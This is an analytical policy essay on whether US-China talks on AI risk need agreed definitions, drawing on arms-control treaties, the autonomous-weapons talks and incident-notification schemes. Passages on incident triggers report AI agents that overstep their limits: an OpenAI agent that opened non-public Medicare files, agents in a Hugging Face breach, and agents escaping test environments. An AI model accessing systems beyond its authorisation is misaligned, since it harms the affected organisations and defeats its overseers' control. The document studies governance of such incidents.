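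For autonomous weapons, the Chinese definition is the narrower one. A drone that an officer could recall would still be autonomous under the American definition, but it would not meet all five Chinese conditions for an unacceptable weapon, because one of them is that the weapon cannot be stopped. The other four are lethality, full autonomy throughout the mission, indiscriminate killing and the ability to evolve beyond what people can predict. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would forbid very little, since few armies would want a weapon that they could neither predict nor stop.

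### Did any commitment rest on a glossary?

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, has made the boldest claim for a glossary's influence. In January 2025, he told the Brookings panel that the Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the glossaries appeared in August 2024, only three months before the presidents made their statement, and Jake Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

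It's more plausible that the dialogue itself helped. By the spring of 2024, the experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings. Kahl, who claimed less than Forrest did, told the panel that this point had emerged in the talks and that the two presidents later endorsed it. This doesn't prove that the experts influenced the presidents, since officials could easily have reached such a basic principle without them.

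The P5 glossary has a similar problem. In January 2022, days after China submitted the second edition, the five governments declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used that sentence in the 1980s, decades before the glossary existed. *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025), by a former US assistant secretary of state for arms control matters, reviews what the five have achieved together and what they should discuss next, but does not mention the glossary. Senior contacts among the five all but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, despite the agreed vocabulary.

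The clearest result of these glossaries is that they have led to others. The National Academies credit the scientists' work with starting the P5 project, and Xiao Qian told the Brookings panel that the P5 project had encouraged the AI experts. She reasoned that if five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms, China and the United States should be able to as well.

The AI project also produced a new Chinese definition of loss of control. Li found no established definition for AI in the Chinese literature when he began his entry, so he wrote one. American officials can now consult his entry to see what a Chinese colleague might mean by the phrase, and which parts come from government guidance and which from Li. So far, neither government has published anything that shows it has used the entry.

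### Do glossaries replace negotiation?

The Diplomat reported that unnamed critics saw the P5 glossary as a distraction when it appeared. The NPT obliges the five states to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and Countryman accuses them of "studiously ignoring" that duty. The critics probably thought the glossary gave the five something to show countries without nuclear weapons while keeping all their warheads. Li Bin and Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior American arms control official, disagreed and called the work a necessary step towards mutual understanding.

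Nobody has identified a negotiation that the P5 glossary displaced, though the critics are right that a glossary can make inactivity look like progress. The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010, while the P5 project was getting under way. At the 2012 conference where the five agreed on the glossary's work plan, the Americans briefed the others on activities at their former nuclear test site and showed them the centre that handles treaty notifications. None of this had to wait for definitions. The glossary also doesn't seem to have taken up time that officials needed for disarmament. Countryman, who wants nine or ten P5 meetings a year, says that none of the disarmament officials in the five ministries are overworked.

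He argues, more usefully, that joint statements can distract the parties from explaining their positions to one another. A glossary with a single agreed text can do the same, because the parties have to bargain over every word. Parallel definitions avoid that bargaining, but they are less useful when two governments must apply a rule to the same event, since each could follow its own definition and reach a different answer.

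Dong Ting argues in an article for Tsinghua CISS that countries choose their terms for AI risk to suit their interests. In her view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents the big American companies both as the source of the danger and as essential partners in controlling it. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which supports its demand for a larger say in the rules. If she is right, officials negotiating a glossary will already be arguing about who should govern AI, and they may need as long as they would for a treaty.

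The P5 governments published the first edition of their glossary about six years after they first discussed definitions. At that rate, an official US-China glossary of AI dangers begun in late 2026 would appear in 2032. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their first glossaries about a year after their working group met, probably in large part because neither had to accept the other's wording.

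## Did past arms-control agreements need agreed definitions first?

Past arms-control agreements generally did not need agreed definitions first. States signed two of the most important ones, on nuclear and biological weapons, without defining the weapons. Definitions mattered more where a treaty set a numerical limit or sent inspectors, and gaps in those definitions led to disputes that lasted for years. But agreeing on a definition doesn't guarantee a treaty. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed in September 2026 on what such a weapon is, and two months later they still would not commit to negotiating a treaty.

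### Two treaties that never define the weapon

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges most of its parties not to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but it defines neither. The drafters could easily have found a definition in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Latin American governments had banned nuclear weapons from their region a year earlier. That treaty describes a device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and suited to warlike use. The NPT worked without a definition, probably because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. The words "other nuclear explosive devices" also closed the most obvious loophole, since a government could otherwise have claimed that its bomb was for civilian work such as digging canals.

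The treaty does define a nuclear-weapon state, as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition had to be exact because it determines which states can join without giving up their nuclear weapons. China qualifies, having first tested a bomb in 1964, but India did not test one until 1974. The parts of the system that inspectors check are precise too. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute defines the types of nuclear material that the agency measures, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

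The NPT does not define "control", and this has caused disputes. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer control over their weapons, but the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them in a war. The United States has argued since the 1960s that it transfers nothing because it keeps control in peacetime. Russia and China now argue that the arrangement conflicts with the treaty. The word also causes difficulty in statements about "human control" of AI, and the NPT's history suggests that governments can leave it undefined for decades but will argue about what it means.

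The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing specific agents. A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it. Because the ban depends on purpose and quantity, it also covers organisms that did not exist in 1972, including any designed with the help of AI.

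The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Producing tonnes of weaponised anthrax clearly broke the convention as written, so the problem was the lack of inspectors rather than an imprecise definition.

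The Biological Weapons Convention had done without lists of agents and threshold quantities for twenty years. The pressure for them came from a plan in the 1990s to add inspections, which reopened the argument about definitions. Russia wanted the lists so that inspectors would have something objective to check. Western governments worried that people would come to treat a list as the whole ban. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, mainly because it thought the inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

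Both treaties also had political advantages that an AI agreement may lack. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by accepting the 1972 ban. The NPT let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

### A purpose test with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has one of the most careful definitions in arms control. It counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. It defines a toxic chemical by its effects on living things and lists the permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

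Chlorine shows why the purpose test is useful. No government would ban chlorine, because waterworks need it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town.

Intentions are hard to inspect, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The first contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The other two contain chemicals with more legitimate uses, which companies must declare above certain amounts. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, when they are used as weapons.

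This arrangement held up in a difficult case after someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichoks were not on the schedules, but the attack still broke the convention because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. The parties then argued about which chemicals to add. In November 2019 they adopted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They updated their shared definition even though Britain blamed Russia for the attack and Russia denied involvement.

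Even this definition left a gap, because the convention permits chemicals for law enforcement without specifying exactly which ones. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 100 hostages. The parties took until 2021 to decide, over Russian opposition, that spraying such chemicals to subdue people was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

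The negotiators did not start with this definition but worked it out over about twelve years, alongside the inspections, the schedules and the rules for industry. For almost seventy years before the 1993 convention, states had a much vaguer ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and governments later disagreed over whether that included tear gas, which American forces used in Vietnam. The convention settled the point by forbidding riot control agents as a method of warfare.

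### "Heavy" missiles and defences in space

A missing definition did the most damage in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and not to convert launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans cared about the second commitment because a bigger missile can carry more warheads, so a freeze on launchers would limit little if each one held a much larger missile.

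The two delegations could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. On the day of signing, the Americans issued a unilateral statement regretting this and announcing that they would treat as heavy any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet side never accepted the statement. The negotiators did agree that neither country would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos, and they put the limit at 10 to 15 percent, but they set no such number for the missiles themselves.

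The Soviet Union soon began to deploy the SS-19, which fitted into modified silos and could carry six warheads. It was much larger than the SS-11 it replaced and carried roughly three times the payload. It counted as heavy under the American definition, but that definition was a unilateral statement, which binds at most the country that makes it. The State Department later concluded that the Soviet Union had not violated the agreement. Many Americans still felt cheated, and opponents of arms control used the episode against later treaties.

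SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, supplied the missing definition. It defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the date of signature. That missile was the SS-19, so the definition was exact, but it made the disputed weapon the upper limit for light missiles. The Soviet Union had good reason to accept this definition because it had already built the SS-19. The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both countries broadly observed it for several years.

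The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, shows that a definition can cause a dispute too. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and described such a defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It also banned developing and testing space-based defences. In an attached statement, the parties agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles".

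The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that might use lasers in space, and two years later his administration announced a new reading of the treaty. The administration's lawyers argued that the definition described the technology of 1972, so the ban on testing in space applied only to that technology, and the United States could test lasers there as long as it did not deploy them. The Soviet Union, the treaty's chief American negotiator and Senator Sam Nunn all rejected this. They read "currently" to mean that the three components were examples, so the ban covered lasers as well. Congress used its control of the budget to keep tests within this stricter reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

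The dispute arose even though the drafters had foreseen new technology and written a clause about it. A government that wanted to test a laser had a strong motive to find an ambiguity, and no wording could have removed that motive. But a definition without the word "currently" would have made the argument harder to defend.

### Twelve years to describe an autonomous weapon

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest precedent for AI, because they include the United States and China and concern software that acts without a person. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

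Governments began discussing lethal autonomous weapons there in 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the topics for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), including a "characterisation" that would promote a common understanding of the weapons' features. By December 2021 the group's work had not led to treaty negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'*.

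In 2023 the experts were given a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. They spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on a single evolving draft. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) compares a similar formula from the group's chair with an older one that mentioned only selecting and engaging. The extra verb could matter because an ordinary landmine arguably selects and engages whoever steps on it, but it doesn't identify anyone.

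Progress on the definition was slow and uneven. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that in one week of September 2025 delegates debated the chair's revised definition on Thursday and new wording from the Red Cross on Friday. At the same session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to keep the description broad. A month later, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition as one of the main disagreements and thought the negotiating group might well fail to reach consensus. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that the chair was still offering new wording for the definition paragraph on 31 August 2026, the opening day of the last session.

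The group reached consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Before it adopted the text, the chair read out his understanding of the paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He described it as a "working characterization" based on what a system can do. Delegates had considered and rejected versions based on what a system was designed to do. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers does depend on design, and covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A capability test is harder to evade, because a manufacturer can't get around it by describing the product differently.

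The chair also explained a phrase about a "specific group of targets". A drone sent to attack a particular formation chosen by officers apparently falls outside the description, but one sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls inside, because the machine selects which objects to hit. The group took years to reach this useful distinction.

To reach consensus, states settled for a text that committed none of them. In the same transcript, Turkey accepts the paragraph because it is "descriptive" and without prejudice to future understandings, and adds that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to the design and development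 of weapons, or to their predictability and reliability. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Stop Killer Robots says the changes substantially diluted three years of work. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) nevertheless described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

A week later, delegates drew different conclusions from it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records their statements at a preparatory meeting. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and wanted to negotiate a treaty. The American delegate wanted more time for legal and technical work. A characterization had "long eluded us", the delegate said, partly because the technology was changing so fast and partly because the characterization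 had to be neither too broad nor too narrow. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China praised the consensus and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Italy liked the characterization because it was broad enough for negotiators to refine later.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument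 within two years. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

The governments that resisted binding rules in 2021 mostly still resisted them in November 2026, after the group had a definition, which suggests that the lack of one was not the main obstacle. The definition may have helped in a smaller way. Human Rights Watch considers the September text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and the countries that want a treaty can now start from that text.

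### The case for defining first

Some experts want an early definition because they worry about false agreement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to define "meaningful human control" so that they can't use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. SALT I supports his argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a sentence about heavy missiles that each interpreted differently.

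SALT also suggests that it is easiest for states to agree on a definition before they know whose weapons it will restrict. By 1972 the Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19, which very probably explains why its delegation would not define a "heavy" missile. If AI follows the same pattern, states will find it harder to agree on what counts as a reportable incident each time one country's company has an embarrassing one. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face has already given American officials a reason to prefer a narrow definition.

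Numerical limits need agreed definitions most, because the parties can't apply a limit until they know what to count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, defined a long list of terms. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The rule was unrealistic, but both sides could apply it in the same way. A definition used for verification doesn't have to describe the danger accurately, as long as inspectors on both sides would reach the same total.

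### The case for letting definitions follow

On the opposing view, if the Americans had refused to sign SALT I without a definition of "heavy", they might have got one, but they might also have lost the freeze on launchers while Soviet numbers were still rising. The lack of a definition did real damage, though probably less than having no agreement would have. The two governments agreed on a definition in the next round of talks, by which time they knew which missile was in dispute.

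Definitions often emerge during negotiations, because the parties have to decide what each definition will be used for. The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test makes sense only together with its inspections, and its drafters had to know what companies would declare before they could write the schedules. A group that defines a danger in the abstract has to guess how its definition will be used. The experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to guess because their mandate required them not to prejudge the nature of the instrument. Delegations that feared a treaty therefore had reason to resist any wording that might later appear in one.

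A government that wants no rules can also delay them by asking for another year of work on definitions, and it loses nothing by doing so. It is hard to prove that any government did this in Geneva, and the American explanation, that the technology kept changing, is reasonable.

Good definitions also don't ensure that an agreement will last. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend US-Russian limits largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear build-up, neither of which concerns the meaning of a treaty term.

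These cases are too few and too different to establish a general rule, but they fit a fairly simple pattern. States can leave a danger undefined when they recognise it on sight and want roughly the same thing, as with a nuclear explosion. They need exact terms when they count something, inspect it or give some countries rights that others lack. When one party has a strong interest in something the agreement might forbid, vague wording makes it easier for that party to sign and later dispute what the agreement covers.

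### Confidence-building instead of arms control

The US-China talks may not need exact terms yet, because they are not arms control. Lonergan points out that the planned dialogue and incident channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which appeal to both governments because they want the military advantages of AI but also fear what it might do in a crisis. MacCarthy and Schonander also warn against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation.

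If they are right, Washington and Beijing can tolerate looser wording, because neither will use it to count the other's models or to prove a violation. The US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, also from 1972, required ships watching the other side's vessels to stay "well clear" but set no minimum distance. Officers from the two navies then met every year to discuss the cases that had worried them, and gradually worked out what the phrase meant in practice.

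Other voluntary measures did need numbers. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European governments, the United States and Canada promised to announce major military manoeuvres, defined as those involving more than 25,000 troops, at least 21 days in advance. The promise was not legally binding, but without a figure each government could have decided that its own exercise was not "major". In 1986, the governments lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and added inspections.

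How precisely terms must be defined therefore depends mainly on what officials have to do under a measure. Two governments can exchange lessons about testing AI models with hardly any agreed terms. But if an official has to decide quickly whether to notify a rival government, a phrase like "serious incident" may be too vague, even when the promise to notify is voluntary.

Governments also fight over the wording of voluntary texts. The September text on autonomous weapons was non-binding, but delegations still spent the final night arguing about language and recording their reservations, because they knew that its descriptions could later become treaty clauses. American officials who fear that the dialogue with China will drift towards enforceable limits may bargain just as hard over the word "incident".

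States may be able to make some narrow promises before they agree on a general definition. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that two countries agree that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times. They could understand that rule without settling what "control" means for every other use of AI. Perry World House also thinks that agreements on nuclear uses of AI may have better prospects than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons in general.

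### Where the comparison with AI fails

The SALT negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph silos. AI has no comparable unit to count. A developer can copy a model in minutes and run it thousands of times at once. It is unclear whether a treaty should count the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case as separate systems, as the two models they ran on, or as one experiment. It is also unclear whether a slightly retrained model should count as a new system or a new version of the old one.

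Data centres and advanced chips are easier to count, and several laws already use the number of computing operations in training to identify the most powerful models. An agreement could limit these figures as earlier treaties limited missile silos. But each silo held one missile of roughly known size, while a developer can improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more computing time for each task. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the count whether an agent had escaped its test environment.

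The tests in the older treaties work only partly for AI. A purpose test suits misuse, since a terrorist and a vaccine researcher may use the same model for different ends, but it doesn't suit loss of control, which nobody intends. The biological and chemical treaties also test for quantity, which means little when a model can be copied a million times. The capability test from the autonomous weapons talks could be too broad. Few machines can find and attack a tank on their own, but many general-purpose models can do something dangerous, so a definition based on what a model "is capable of" could cover nearly all of them.

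The more serious difference is how fast AI changes. The superpowers took seven years to repair the definition of a heavy missile, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than two years to list a nerve agent that had already poisoned people. OpenAI went from its first model with High cyber capability to its first with Critical capability in about seven months. If governments negotiated a threshold at the pace of SALT II, the models it described would be out of use by the time they agreed.

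The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer, because its general rule stays the same while its lists can change. An AI agreement could combine a lasting rule, such as one against agents entering foreign networks without instructions, with an annex of tests and behaviours that engineers revise. The annex would have to change much faster than the convention's lists, where a change normally takes effect 180 days after its approval. Legislators might object to a binding treaty whose contents changed several times a year. With a voluntary measure of the kind Lonergan describes, the two governments could revise the annex without asking legislators.

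## How would a definition tell one government when to warn another?

A definition can tell one government when to warn another only if officials can apply it in the first hours of an incident, when most of the facts are missing. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no such definition yet. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, suggested that a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash might count as an incident. He also asked who would be at each end of the channel.

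Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect different events to trigger a warning. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly if an event affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. If an agent entered a hospital's booking system without authorisation, copied nothing and left, the incident would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. To apply Sisson's distinction, officials would also have to find out whether the intrusion was deliberate.

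### The IAPS plan and its naval model

The most developed American plan comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. writing shared definitions and taxonomies of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
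3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would include technical officials, companies, and both military and civilian cybersecurity staff. The two countries would build this structure in phases. Definitions come first on the list, which makes sense because a notification procedure has to specify which events require a warning.

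Godek and Elmgren base the structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both sides. The naval talks only partly support this conclusion, because they were already regular and narrow when China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

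The naval model also suits the fourth function better than the third, since the participants review past encounters instead of responding to emergencies. The agreement was three years old when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the collision, as they had after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to logogram, the newsletter where Elmgren and his colleague Clarissa Koh previewed the IAPS research. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls on it require 48 hours' notice.

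A definition cannot make an official warn another government, and agreements are hard to write even after years of practice. The US and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) relays a report that the memorandum was still unfinished in November and that officials within the US administration disagreed about it.

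In their preview, Elmgren and Koh had already defined an AI incident as a "discrete event" in which an AI system's misuse, malfunction, compromise or unexpected behaviour puts lives or property at risk and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. "Discrete" rules out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. The definition has a practical advantage over the American term "control incident" because it covers both malfunction and misuse, so the caller doesn't have to decide which has occurred.

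The threshold is high, though, and the sender may not know whether the event has reached it. An American official who learns that an agent has entered a Chinese network can't easily tell whether China needs an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh would also send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other channels and keep accusations out of this one. But in the first hours of an intrusion, officials may not know whether a state is responsible. They would then open this channel for an incident that they might later have to move to another.

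The paper acknowledges that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but argues that the risks are advancing too fast to wait for those systems to be finished. A shared way of classifying incidents could draw on existing databases and reporting forms. In the paper, "definitions first" therefore seems to mean that definitions are the new body's first job, not a condition for creating it.

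### What triggered a warning in nuclear agreements

In the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to do so if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference.

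"Unexplained" is the most useful word in the agreement for anyone drafting an AI trigger, because it meant that not knowing the cause of an incident was itself a reason to call. The drafters could use such an open word because the rest of the trigger was very narrow. Possible nuclear detonations are rare, and neither government could have wanted the other to be left guessing about one.

The 1971 agreement did not cover power stations. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months, and the United States and China later joined it.

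Under the convention, a state must give notice of an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material if the material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention gives no figure for "significance", so the state that had the accident judges how much it matters to its neighbours. The notice must include the "assumed or established cause", so a government can report its best guess and correct it later.

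Vague wording works tolerably for radiation because physicists in different countries largely agree on which doses are dangerous, and so interpret it in much the same way. AI specialists have no comparable agreement about which uncontrolled AI agents are dangerous. Radiation is also hard to hide from a neighbour with detectors, as Moscow discovered after the Chernobyl accident. But an agent that reads some files and leaves may not set off any alarm, and a government that kept quiet about it might never be found out.

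In 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to set up a more routine channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, examines them as a model for the AI channel. The American and Russian centres are open around the clock and send short messages in a fixed format, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks that agreeing on such a format could push two governments to start working out the technical and organisational questions. In that case, they would agree on the format first, and it would help them produce the definitions.

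### Levels instead of a line

After Chernobyl, nuclear officials also wanted a common way to express how bad an accident was. In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, the loss of radiation barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety measures. Because failed safety measures count, a near miss can reach level 3 even if no radiation escapes. The IAEA asks participating countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

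A scale that counted failed safeguards as well as harm would give the British test runs of AI agents in July 2026 a low but visible rating, and foreign engineers would have a reason to read the report. The runs hurt nobody, so a scale that measured only harm would rate them at zero.

INES is much less helpful in an emergency. Each country rates its own accidents, and the first rating can be far too low. Japanese regulators gave the Fukushima accident a provisional 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 only on 12 April. The IAEA designed the scale to explain events to the public and advises against using it to decide on emergency measures.

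The Chinese scholar Liu Chong also prefers gradations for AI, proposing "risk changes and response levels" in place of a fixed red line. A government's response would then depend on how much the danger had grown. It could send a low-level notice without admitting to a violation, whereas under a red line any notice comes close to admitting that somebody has crossed it. For example, if an AI agent strayed into a foreign university's test server, the government might include the incident in the next regular exchange of reports. If the agent reached a hospital, officials would call the same day, and if it reached an early-warning system, they would notify leaders immediately, at any hour.

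Negotiators would have to agree on three thresholds for four levels, but only one for a red line. The phrase "risk changes" is also a problem, because a risk can change without an incident. If an American laboratory discovered that its new model could break into well-defended networks, the risk to other countries would change, but American officials would be unlikely to want to tell Beijing about an unreleased model's abilities. They would probably agree to levels only for events that had already happened.

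### The OECD's definition

The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Harm includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property, communities or the environment. It also includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't done so is a hazard.

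This definition suits a public database, which benefits from collecting many cases, but it would be far too broad as a trigger for warnings between rivals. A biased hiring program in Ohio could count as an incident, though China would not need a warning about it. The clause on intellectual property would also let Washington use the channel to complain that Chinese companies copy American models. The definition is also too narrow, because an AI agent that had entered a power grid's controls but not yet acted would count only as a hazard, not an incident, even though an early warning would be most valuable then. China also has a political reason to hesitate, since it is not a member of the OECD.

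Two governments could start from the OECD's category of "serious" incidents and add selected hazards. Yoshua Bengio has called for a common definition of an AI incident. Simple arithmetic shows why one would help even if both governments were honest.

### An honest government that looks dishonest

Suppose State A has promised to tell State B about every "serious" AI incident on its territory, but the two have never defined the word. In this invented example, State A has 100 events in one year. A considers 30 of them serious and reports them all. B would call 20 of the 100 serious, including 12 of the 30 that A reported.

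| | Serious under B's definition | Not serious under B's definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A does not report it | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A has kept its word, but if B's intelligence services find out about the other events, B will conclude that A concealed 8 of the 20 that mattered. B will also regard 18 of A's 30 reports as unnecessary, and may suspect that A sent them to bury the important ones.

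The two governments agree about 74 of the 100 events, but 62 of those are events that neither thinks worth reporting.

The mismatch also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose A deliberately hides 3 of the 12 events that both consider serious. B now counts 11 missing reports instead of 8, and it can't tell which events A hid and which A didn't consider serious. If both applied a single definition in the same way, every missing report would be a mistake or a lie, and B could reasonably demand an explanation for each.

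A and B could manage without a single definition if A reported every event that is serious under either of their definitions, 38 in all. This would eliminate the 8 apparent concealments, although the 18 needless reports would remain. A would have to know B's definition but not accept it, so parallel definitions like those the Brookings and Tsinghua experts published could be enough. However, A would have to report events it considers trivial, some of them embarrassing, because its rival cares about them.

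The two could also promise to report only the 12 events that both definitions cover. B would hear about fewer of the events that worry it, but it would have no grounds to accuse A of breaking the promise over the other 8.

### The Medicare files

Much also depends on who knows about an event and when, as a case from 2026 shows. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

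The United States and Australia are close allies whose officials talk often, so the lack of a hotline doesn't explain the delay. For at least the first 44 days, until the start of August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so no definition could have prompted a warning from the American side. The Australian government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August the company discovered it.

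The table applies several possible triggers to the case, as if the United States had owed Australia a warning.

| Trigger | Would the Medicare case have qualified? |
|---|---|
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No, as far as is publicly known |
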